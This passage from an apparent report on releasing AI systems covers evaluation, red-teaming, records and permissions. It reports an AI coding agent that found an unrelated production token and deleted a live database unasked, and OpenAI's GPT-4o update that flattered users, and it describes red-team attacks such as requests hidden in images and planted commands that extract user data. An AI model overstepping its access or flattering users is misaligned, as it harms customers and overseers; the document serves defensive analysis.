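
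They also compared these checks with how soon hospitals adopted generative AI. Among hospitals that were already using it or planned to within a year, those that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did only one, after adjusting for size, ownership and several other differences. This could be because thorough testing slows a release, but the survey covered only one point in time, and cautious managers may both test more and buy later. Hospitals that did none of the checks were also less likely to be early users than those that did one, so less testing didn't always go with earlier adoption.

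Generative AI has since overtaken predictive AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of hospitals using generative tools built into their electronic records nearly doubled, from 31.5% to 61%. Counting other generative tools as well, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. They called this more than double the 2024 rate, but their 2024 figure counted only built-in tools. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded appointments, at 73% of hospitals.

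In the questionnaire for that survey, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked hospitals what share of their generative tools anyone had checked on local data for accuracy, bias and performance after release. Richwine and colleagues reported on adoption and suppliers but not on the answers about these checks. The rise from 63% to 71% therefore applies to sepsis alerts and readmission scores, and doesn't show whether hospitals tested the note-writing tools that most of them now use.

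### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released a flawed update to GPT-4o, a model that 500 million people a week were using and the default in ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and went through the review step by step, in unusual detail, to explain how it had let the update through.

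| Check before release | Result | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| Safety evaluations | No failure mentioned | Could stop a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Advisory |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Decisive |
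| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the expert testers explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to weigh good scores against the testers' vague unease. It decided to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

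The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Yet the A/B test also measured thumbs up and thumbs down, along with which answers users preferred and how much they used the product. If people like being agreed with, a sycophantic model will do well on such a test because it is sycophantic. Adding more users would not have removed this bias, and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

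OpenAI had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. The problem seems to have come from combining them, just as the broadband company could run into problems by making two cuts that were each reasonable alone.

The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most of the exposure therefore lasted four or five days.

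Neither account mentions a deadline or a competitor. By OpenAI's account, it ran every check in its process for such an update, but those checks were limited. Its published rules for how models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. Research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, hadn't yet become part of that process. The company tested for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

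Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a new version first.

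The sycophancy test is the easiest of these to carry out, because a team can write the questions, set a passing score and see whether a new version meets it. Blocking a launch on testers' impressions is harder, because some experienced tester will probably dislike the tone of almost any update. The company therefore needs to decide in advance how many objections, or how serious an objection, should stop a release. OpenAI didn't say what threshold it would use or who could overrule the testers.

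## Red-teaming and security testing

A red team looks for unusual requests that an evaluation misses, because an attacker who finds one can repeat it. Suppose the broadband company's assistant has a 1% chance of paying an undeserved refund each time it receives a certain kind of message. Honest customers would hardly ever write such a message, so the evaluation scores could still be excellent. But a fraudster who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one refund.

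The term "red-teaming" covers very different amounts of work. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed research and industry cases and found that its meaning was still unsettled. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". If a release file records only that red-teaming took place, a manager can't tell whether testers spent an afternoon asking rude questions or a month attacking the whole service.

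### Attacking the whole application

A red team for a finished application has to attack the model and everything connected to it. For the broadband company's assistant, that means at least five parts:

| Part | What testers try | What the pilot showed about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Talking it into abusive or dangerous replies | Little, because the volunteers had no reason to try |
| Instructions | Getting it to ignore the company's rules on refunds | Little, for the same reason |
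| Connected data | Hiding commands in text the assistant reads; asking for another customer's details | Almost nothing, because the customer records had no names |
| Tools | Getting a second refund for one fault; changing somebody else's address | Nothing, because the assistant couldn't change anything |
| Accounts and surrounding software | Trying old or default passwords; sending requests without logging in | Nothing about the public chat window, which didn't exist yet |

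The volunteers were employees doing their jobs, and nobody was attacking the assistant. The pilot's 3,000 clean drafts are therefore no evidence that it can resist an attack.

Some weaknesses can't appear in a pilot. For example, if no customers take part, one customer can't see another's bill. Other weaknesses are harmless until release. If the assistant obeys a command hidden in a customer's complaint during the pilot, the worst it can do is write an odd draft, which a volunteer deletes, but after release the same command could trigger a refund.

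### What Microsoft's testers found

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's central red team, which carried out more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Simple tricks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated attacks, and sometimes better. One model usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but often complied when they put the request in an image.

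The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of an application. In one operation, the testers got an application to reveal its internal functions, planted a command that made it write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Testing the model alone couldn't have uncovered this, because the functions and user data were in the application, not the model.

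Sometimes the weakness had nothing to do with AI. A video-processing application contained an outdated version of a common software component that could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal resources. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

A model supplier's tests cover only the first row of the table, and even those results can overstate or understate the assistant's risk. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the assistant because a filter blocks it. A model that passes every test may still pay fraudsters once it has the refund tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argued that the harm a model can do depends on whether an application uses it for creative writing or to summarise patients' records.

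The team did not report what the work cost, but much of it needs people who are in short supply. A language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but the team needed specialists to judge replies about medicine or weapons. To check an image generator for gender bias, testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

Microsoft's red team did about 1.5 times as much testing in 2025 as in the year before. Over the past year, Microsoft also used ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and another eight firms and government institutes for severe risks such as biological weapons. The broadband company can test a refund tool without a weapons expert, but it needs someone who understands both language models and its billing system, and it may have only one or two such people.

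### From a finding to a fix

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to reduce them. Each finding therefore adds work for a team that probably already has a launch date. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommended repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness. For example, a broadband company might make its assistant ask for a postcode before discussing an account. If the assistant tells people when the postcode is wrong, an attacker can keep guessing.

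Testers need to repeat an attack many times after a repair, because the same attack doesn't succeed every time. If an attack worked in 10% of tries before the repair, there is a 59% chance that five tries in a row will fail even if the repair did nothing. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Testers should then vary the wording, since the developers may have blocked only the wording that was reported. Software makes the repetition much easier. Microsoft's red team built a free tool, PyRIT, that can generate attacks, send them in bulk and score the replies.

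Red teams need to repeat their tests after a model update, even if the new model is better, because the update can introduce weaknesses the old model didn't have. Larger models can often understand encoded commands that smaller models can't. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them more likely to follow an attacker's.

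Retesting is easy to drop because it comes last. Suppose a company allows ten working days before launch: four for attacks, four for repairs and two for retesting. The finished assistant arrives three days late, and the launch date doesn't move. If the testers still take their four days, the developers have only three for repairs that need four. That leaves no time for retesting, though the company can still truthfully report that it completed its red-teaming.

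Tests of connected systems can also be weaker because developers often connect the live systems late, and those systems belong to other departments. The billing department may not want anyone attacking its database in the week before a launch, so the testers get a mock-up, which may not have the same weaknesses. If the team ranks correctness above security, as the practitioners in Pan and colleagues' study did, it will probably spend any spare time on wrong answers. This is an inference from how projects usually run, and nobody seems to have counted which security tests teams drop first.

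Microsoft describes a process that left more opportunity to fix problems in its account of Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites. The company first identified privacy risks and risks from hidden commands, then red-teamed the feature with realistic attacks and added several layers of protection. It launched the feature as a preview, with user controls and ways to collect feedback.

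### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment service on which applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. A company called Paradox.ai makes it. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, spent a few hours looking for weaknesses, as they described in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

Researchers tried to manipulate Olivia, the McHire chatbot, and failed, apparently because it could only choose from preset replies. They then noticed a login link for Paradox staff and guessed a very common default password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant. From there they could open other applicants' chats by changing the record number in a request. This kind of flaw, in which software returns a record without checking whether the person asking may see it, is called an insecure direct object reference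 (IDOR). A red team that attacked only the chatbot could have concluded that McHire was secure.

Carroll and Curry said the flaws exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. That probably overstates the number of people. Paradox said in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the chat records contained no personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which included applicants' names and contact details. So 64 million is better read as the approximate number of accessible chats, and Paradox didn't say how many people they covered.

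According to Krebs on Security (2025), Paradox ran yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Paradox said that none of them had found the flaw that exposed the chats. Krebs on Security also reported that in February 2019 Paradox announced it had passed audits against two well-known security standards. Paradox told the site that it hadn't held its contractors to its internal standards at the time of the 2019 audit. None of this suggests that Paradox skipped a test to launch sooner. The tests may have left out the staff login and the restaurants' side of the service, or covered both and missed the flaw.

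Two ordinary checks would have caught the problem: a regular search for unused accounts, and a check that old accounts meet current password rules. Nobody had logged into the test account since 2019, and Paradox acknowledged that it should have shut the account down. Paradox had tightened its password rules since then without applying them to that account. The broadband company could make the same mistake by leaving its fifty pilot accounts open after release.

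The other check is to sign in as one restaurant and request the chats of someone who applied to another. This check matters more because closing the old account would still have left the chats open to anyone else with a restaurant login. It takes two test accounts and a few minutes, but somebody has to think of restaurant owners as possible attackers.

The researchers couldn't find a security contact at Paradox, so they emailed people at random. The password stopped working within two hours of their report arriving, and Paradox confirmed the next day that it had fixed both problems. The company has since promised a public contact address and rewards for people who report flaws.

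### McKinsey's Lilli

In 2023 McKinsey launched Lilli, an internal assistant that searches the firm's research and can analyse documents. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to attack it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Twenty-two of them didn't require a login, and one of those let an outsider send commands to the database. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 of AI usage. The $20 covers one attack with an agent CodeWall had already built, not a full security test.

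CodeWall claimed access to 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), judged the flaw credible but the scale unproven, because CodeWall hadn't separated what its agent could have reached from what it opened. McKinsey said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. It also said the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk, according to ig.technology. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a database can list files without containing them.

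The evidence about earlier testing comes mainly from Price, who said McKinsey tests its systems rigorously. Price also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. But Price is an outsider who sells a rival kind of test, and McKinsey's statement to The Stack didn't mention earlier tests. Two years is roughly how long Lilli had been running, and the flaw may be newer. CodeWall's agent had suggested McKinsey as a target partly because of recent updates to Lilli. If one of those updates added the unprotected endpoint, tests run before it couldn't have found the flaw, and the failure was not testing again after the change. Neither company has said when the endpoint appeared.

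The ordinary check is to send a request to every endpoint without logging in, which a script can do for 200 endpoints in minutes. Some of the 22 endpoints may have been open on purpose, as a login page has to be, but an endpoint that records employees' searches in the database should have required a login.

This check would have kept strangers out but would not have found the database flaw, which any of Lilli's thousands of users might still have exploited. The flaw was an unusual version of a very old one. The software handled the contents of a request safely but not the names of its fields, and many testing tools check only the contents. CodeWall tried a widely used free scanner, which also missed the flaw, so a team could have honestly reported a clean scan before release while the flaw remained.

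The agent could also write to the database, where McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts. By CodeWall's account, an attacker could have rewritten them without releasing any new code. McKinsey's consultants would then have been using an assistant that nobody had evaluated. CodeWall claimed that such a change leaves no trace in the logs, which *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* called too absolute, because some companies log database changes. A company can test whether anyone would notice such a change by altering a harmless word in its own assistant's instructions.

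CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. Unlike Paradox, McKinsey had already published a policy for reporting flaws.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used one of Binance's internal AI tools to get further into its systems and then stole $6.3 billion from the company, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This case is harder to learn from than the other two because the exact technical cause is still unknown.

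The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, summarised Binance's initial report. In June an employee on the team that develops its cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers could already see who worked on the team. In September another engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a fake job. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and the AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines. They began moving the money nine days later.

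The Reuters story doesn't mention any earlier testing of the AI tool, so there is no basis for saying whether Binance tested it. Co-chief executive Yi He later said that the company had loosened some employee permissions during its AI push that year, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported Yi He's tentative explanation, given a month after the theft, that overly broad access for internal AI tools may have contributed to it.

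If it is right, the ordinary check would have been to give testers a normal engineer's account, including the AI tool, and see whether they could reach a wallet developer's computer. A team could easily skip this check for an internal tool because, as in a pilot, all the intended users are colleagues. But an attacker who has taken over an engineer's computer looks like a colleague too, and may not need to trick the model, only to ask the tool for something it already has permission to do. Testers who spent all their time trying to manipulate the model would miss that route. If the attackers did trick the model, those would have been the right tests to run.

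Since the theft, Binance has tested its staff with simulated phishing, which seven employees failed, and it plans audits by three outside security companies. Binance also lacked a ready way to stop the attackers once they were in. Suspending withdrawals wasn't enough, and it had to devise procedures for cancelling their authorisations while the theft was under way. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Staff could have discovered that those procedures were missing through an exercise in which they tried to cut off testers playing the thieves.

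## Documentation and records

CodeWall and McKinsey gave different accounts of what the attack on Lilli reached, and a complete log of opened files would have settled most of the disagreement. Nobody can create such a log afterwards. A release should leave eight kinds of record, several of which a company has to start keeping on the first day or not have at all:

| Record | Question it answers | For the broadband company's assistant |
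|---|---|---|
| System description | What did the company release? | The model, instructions, data sources and tools, with the £50 refund limit |
| Test results | How well did it work, and on which tests? | Every question and answer, including failed attempts |
| Known limits | Where should nobody rely on it? | Questions about bereavement or business accounts |
| Impact assessment | Whom could it harm, and how? | Customers who get wrong advice about ending a contract |
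| Named owner | Who can change it or switch it off? | One manager and a deputy |
| Inventory entry | Does the company know it has this system? | A line in a central list, with the risk level |
| Change history | What changed, when and why? | Every edit to the instructions and every new model |
| Activity logs | What did it do in a particular case? | Each conversation, account lookup and refund |

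The inventory entry matters even though it looks trivial, because without one a company can end up with agents it doesn't know about. Many of the Cloud Security Alliance's survey respondents had found such agents.

Suppose a customer complains in June that the assistant promised in March to waive a £180 fee for leaving early. The company finds the conversation in its logs. But it has edited the assistant's instructions 11 times since March and kept only the latest version, so it can't tell whether the March instructions caused the mistake or whether a later edit fixed it.

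A month later the supplier retires the model. The instructions tell the assistant to look up every contract's end date twice, and nobody remembers why. If somebody had noted that the team added this line after the assistant gave 14 wrong dates in testing, the team could try those 14 questions on the new model, with and without the line. Without that note, the team must either keep an instruction that may do nothing or delete one that may be preventing errors.

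### Why documentation slips

The assistant will answer customers just as well without a change history, so a missing one doesn't delay a launch unless someone has required it. The people who may later need the history, such as auditors, a customer's lawyer or an engineer who joins next year, aren't in the launch meeting to ask for it.

Documents also go out of date. If a team makes two changes a week, and one change in ten makes some statement in the system description false, the chance that the description is still entirely correct after ten weeks is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A developer who expects this has a fairly good reason to put off writing the description until the changes slow down, but for many AI products they never do.

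Some records have to be made at the time. A team can describe its current system accurately months after launch, but it can't go back and log earlier conversations or recover test results that nobody saved. VA, for example, couldn't tell which medical notes staff had written with AI. Software can save most of these records, including logs, test outputs and old versions of the instructions. A person has to write down the reason for a change, but writing a sentence that day is much less work than reconstructing the reason a year later.

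### What developers publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, with 45 fields of information for each. It uses only public information and developers' corrections, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Among the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, the share was 56% (135 of 240).

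Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a developer's published account of a system's abilities, risks and tests. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the paper counts only two.) Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents. There was no information about outside testing for 23, and the paper names only three with documented outside tests.

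These figures cover only what developers disclosed, and a developer may have done far more. Staufer and colleagues entered "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. Therefore, at most 25 agents went without internal safety tests, and possibly far fewer. Blank fields in US federal inventories are ambiguous in the same way.

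The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30. A company with good results could easily have mentioned them, so silence is evidence that it had none. The evidence is weak, because a company may show its results to customers in confidence or worry that publishing them would help attackers. HubSpot, which makes business software, had an outside firm carry out a penetration test of its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results, so a buyer can't learn from the public record what the test covered.

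Staufer and colleagues also left out tests of the underlying models, although nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This was the right choice for judging agents, but an agent with a blank safety field may still run on a well-tested model.

The gaps were widest for enterprise agents, which a company like the broadband firm would probably buy. Safety information was missing from 66% of the fields for these agents, compared with 44% for chat products. None of this shows erosion, because most developers had never promised a system card for each agent. Developers published capability scores for nine agents but internal safety results for only five. This suggests that lack of time isn't the whole explanation, though a difference of four agents is small.

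### The British register

A duty to publish records ought to make missing ones easier to interpret, because leaving one out then breaks a rule. In November 2021 the British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for explaining how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool. It later made the standard compulsory for government departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers.

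Few government bodies used the standard at first. Computer Weekly reported that the register held seven records in March 2024. In an earlier survey about AI by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, only eight of the 32 government bodies that responded said they were "always or usually compliant" with the standard. The register had passed 70 records by around May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

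In *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament in November 2025, the minister Ian Murray (2025) put the total number of records at "over 36", which doesn't fit the other figures. That May, Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) had announced 26 recent records from central government and ten from devolved and local bodies. Murray's answer probably gave this count of recent additions as the total.

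It is unclear how many records there should be, so the 125 records cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. A department that missed a tool when compiling its list would still count as complete. The target also left out arm's-length bodies, although the rule covers them.

The audit office's survey can't fill the gap because it relied on organisations' own reports and was done before most of the records were published. A proper audit would search a department's contracts and IT systems for tools and check whether each one had a record. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has also called for better compliance, according to the charity Glitch's *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*.

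Sources disagree even on when the standard became mandatory. Murray said public bodies had been obliged to comply since February 2024. Computer Weekly described that month's announcement as a plan to make the standard mandatory during 2024, and *Designing transparency for government AI* gives the date as 2025. It is therefore unclear whether a department that released a tool without a record in autumn 2024 skipped a required step.

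Still, the rise from seven records to 125 in two years is substantial. It is hard to say how much the rule would have achieved alone, because the government had also set a deadline and, from July 2025, offered public bodies help finding their tools and writing records.

Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or not very informative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

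Agencies can also rewrite their statements. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*, a web page that saves successive versions of the department's statement, shows that in April 2026 the department dropped a commitment that the public would not interact with a chatbot. An AI model wrote the site's summary of the changes, so anyone relying on it should check it against the saved versions. Someone who read only the new statement would have no reason to ask whether the department had launched a chatbot, though the deletion doesn't mean that it has.

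### What the EU requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires many of these records for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. The broadband company's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The duties differ for providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. A company that builds and uses its own hiring tool has both sets of duties.

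| Who | Record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Technical documentation, with test reports, changes and a monitoring plan | Before release, then kept up to date; retained for ten years |
| Provider | Instructions that cover accuracy and known limits | Supplied with the system |
| Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Kept for at least six months |
| Provider | Entry in an EU database | Before release, for most listed uses |
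| Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Kept for at least six months |
| Deployer | Assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | Before first use; mainly public bodies, private firms providing public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| Deployer | Entry in the EU database | Before use; public authorities only |

Six months of log retention is too short for some disputes. Someone rejected for a job in January who learns in September that software ranked the applicants may find that the log has been deleted.

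These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

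The regulation also lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, use a simplified form for technical documentation. A provider that decides a listed use isn't high-risk must still write down its assessment before release and register the system, but the public entry no longer includes a summary of its reasons. This makes a doubtful classification harder for outsiders to spot, although national authorities can request the full assessment. US agencies, by contrast, have to publish a summary of their reasons.

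When a company adapts a bought system to a high-risk use, the original supplier must provide documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that relies on its supplier's testing should check for that exclusion before planning the release, because if it applies, the company may have to produce the evidence alone.

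The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready on time. Without the delay, companies would have had to spend more to meet requirements that nobody had yet specified, and perhaps redo the work once the standards arrived. Some guidance is still to come. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, only three months before the first group of duties begins.

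But a company doesn't need a European standard to save its test results or keep a log. The delay also lets more systems escape the requirements. Suppose one company releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and a rival releases a similar one in January 2028. The rival needs the full set of records from the start, but under these provisions the first company needs none until it significantly changes the tool's design. That gives companies a reason to push pilots into production before 2 December 2027 and to put off improvements afterwards.

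The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the new date extends it to another 16 months of releases for hiring, credit and the other listed uses. The effect will depend partly on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, since suppliers often retire models. The argument for delay is persuasive for formal conformity assessments, which need standards and qualified assessors. It is much weaker for logs and test records, and the EU could have kept the earlier date for those.

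### Does paperwork displace testing?

A tester who spends two days filling in forms has two fewer days for testing. Protti made much the same complaint about Meta's old review process. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare how many tests the same teams ran before and after a documentation rule began.

The Agent Index offers only indirect evidence that certification takes effort away from safety testing. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents, but internal safety results for only five. Such standards include SOC 2, under which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. The gap could just as easily arise because business customers ask for certificates, or because different staff handle certification and testing and the developers keep their test results private.

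The objection applies to some records much more than to others. Someone can write "We red-teamed the assistant" in a minute, even after very little testing. But nobody can honestly produce a file listing 300 attacks, with the date, the version attacked and the 12 that succeeded, unless somebody made the attacks, and software can generate that file during testing. The EU's technical documentation must include test logs and signed, dated test reports, so it should be harder to complete without testing. An impact assessment takes days of separate work. That work is worthwhile if it leads the company to lower the refund limit, but largely wasted if someone writes the assessment after every decision has been made.

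Outside investigators have mostly relied on records made for other purposes. VA's inspectors used prompts that employees had shared with one another, and a study by He and colleagues used a company's history of code changes. FedScoop compared two versions of an inventory and found that Homeland Security had listed a translation tool incorrectly. Outsiders know that OpenAI had a warning about its sycophantic update because the company could still describe its testers' unease.

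Impact assessments have been useful to reporters mainly when the assessments were unfinished, as with Immigration and Customs Enforcement's face-recognition app. Judging assessments by their use to reporters may undervalue them, because a good one can prevent the harm that would have led to an investigation, and agencies don't always publish the contents. But a team with only an hour for documentation before a launch should probably turn on the logs, save the test outputs and store each version of the instructions, because it can't recover those records later.

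## Permissions and human approval

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whereas logs help a company find out afterwards what it did. An agent's permissions usually expand at release. In the broadband company's pilot, volunteers checked every draft and the assistant had no access to live accounts. Nobody had listed either as a protection against the assistant's mistakes. The volunteers were there to try the tool, and connecting live accounts would have taken months.

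Both arrangements end at release. Customers on the website get the assistant's replies directly, and the assistant needs access to live accounts to answer questions about a bill. The launch plan would record the new chat window and data connection, but not the loss of human approval, in which a person must accept a proposed action before the system carries it out. The pilot had that check in practice, but no document required it, so an auditor comparing the launch with the company's rules would find no missing step. To notice the loss, the team would have to write down what prevented each kind of harm in the pilot and what will prevent it in production. For wrongful refunds, the team would write that the assistant couldn't pay anyone during the pilot.

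Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened, but an agent can do serious damage in a single step.

### Limits outside the model

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. The assistant has to be able to pay a £50 refund, but it doesn't need to pay the same customer five times in a week. Limiting the size of each refund also does little to limit the total. If the assistant wrongly paid £50 in each of its 20,000 daily conversations, the company would lose £1 million a day. If the company expects about 100 refunds a day, a daily cap of 150 would hold the loss to £7,500 before somebody had to look. The billing system should enforce the cap, because an instruction to the assistant works only if the model follows it.

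Companies seem more confident that their agents' access is properly limited than their own work justifies. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of the leaders in EMA's survey were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. A security vendor paid for the survey, so the size of the gap is best treated as unconfirmed.

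Developers also try to keep agents away from live systems by working in a test environment, often called staging, which resembles production but serves no customers. This separation works only if passwords and access tokens for one environment fail in the other. If an agent in staging can find a production token, only its instructions keep it out of production.

Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or paying out money, are the natural ones for a person to approve. Rolling the software back to an earlier version doesn't restore deleted data. The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use, or the agent may confirm its own request. A delay can provide much the same protection. If every deletion takes effect after 48 hours, someone has time to notice a mistaken one.

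A company needs backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't delete from. Someone also needs to have restored data from them at least once, since an untested backup may turn out to be empty or unreadable.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published an account a little over 30 hours later. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its side in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Between them, the two accounts show how the agent got from a routine task in staging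 to a live database:

| What the agent did | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Met a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume | A block, outside the model, on deletions nobody had asked for |
| Searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file | Keeping production tokens where an agent in staging can't read them |
| Used the token, which Crane had created for managing web domains, on a database | Least privilege, in the form of a token that worked only for domains |
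| Sent Railway a single deletion request, which took effect at once | Approval by a person, or a delay |
| Took the volume's backups out of PocketOS's reach along with the data | Separate backups that PocketOS controlled |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that Railway gave every token full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that some tokens were limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. However, these narrower tokens mainly limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit which actions it could take. A token for managing the live site's domains might have needed access to the live project, and could perhaps still have deleted its database.

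The missing delay is the most instructive part because Railway already had one in its dashboard, where users had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume. An earlier technical post by Abdelwahab describes how the delay works. API requests skipped it because scripts had always relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. As customers began to hand their work to agents, more of that work went through the unprotected API, even though nobody at Railway had decided to weaken the safeguard.

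When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates its explanation after the action, and the explanation may not match what produced the action. One of the rules the agent quoted was also specifically about git, a program for tracking versions of code, so a literal reader could say it didn't cover cloud storage. But Crane's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the confession. PocketOS had written rules for the agent, but the agent still had access to the database, and the rules didn't stop it from deleting the data.

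According to Crane, Railway's chief executive first responded that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evals (tests) for it. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for a person to review. The agent that deleted the database came from another company and did not go through that process.

On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping its customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reported that Railway later recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also covered the recovery. Many retellings say the data was lost for good because Crane's account ends before the recovery. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, beyond the agent's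 reach, but PocketOS didn't control them and didn't know for more than a day whether they could be used.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. It also recommends a connector for AI tools with a fixed list of functions and short-lived tokens. The connector limits only agents that use it. The agent in April found another way in, and an agent could still get in with an old token left in a file, so Abdelwahab's statement that with the connector "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

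### Grigorev's course platform

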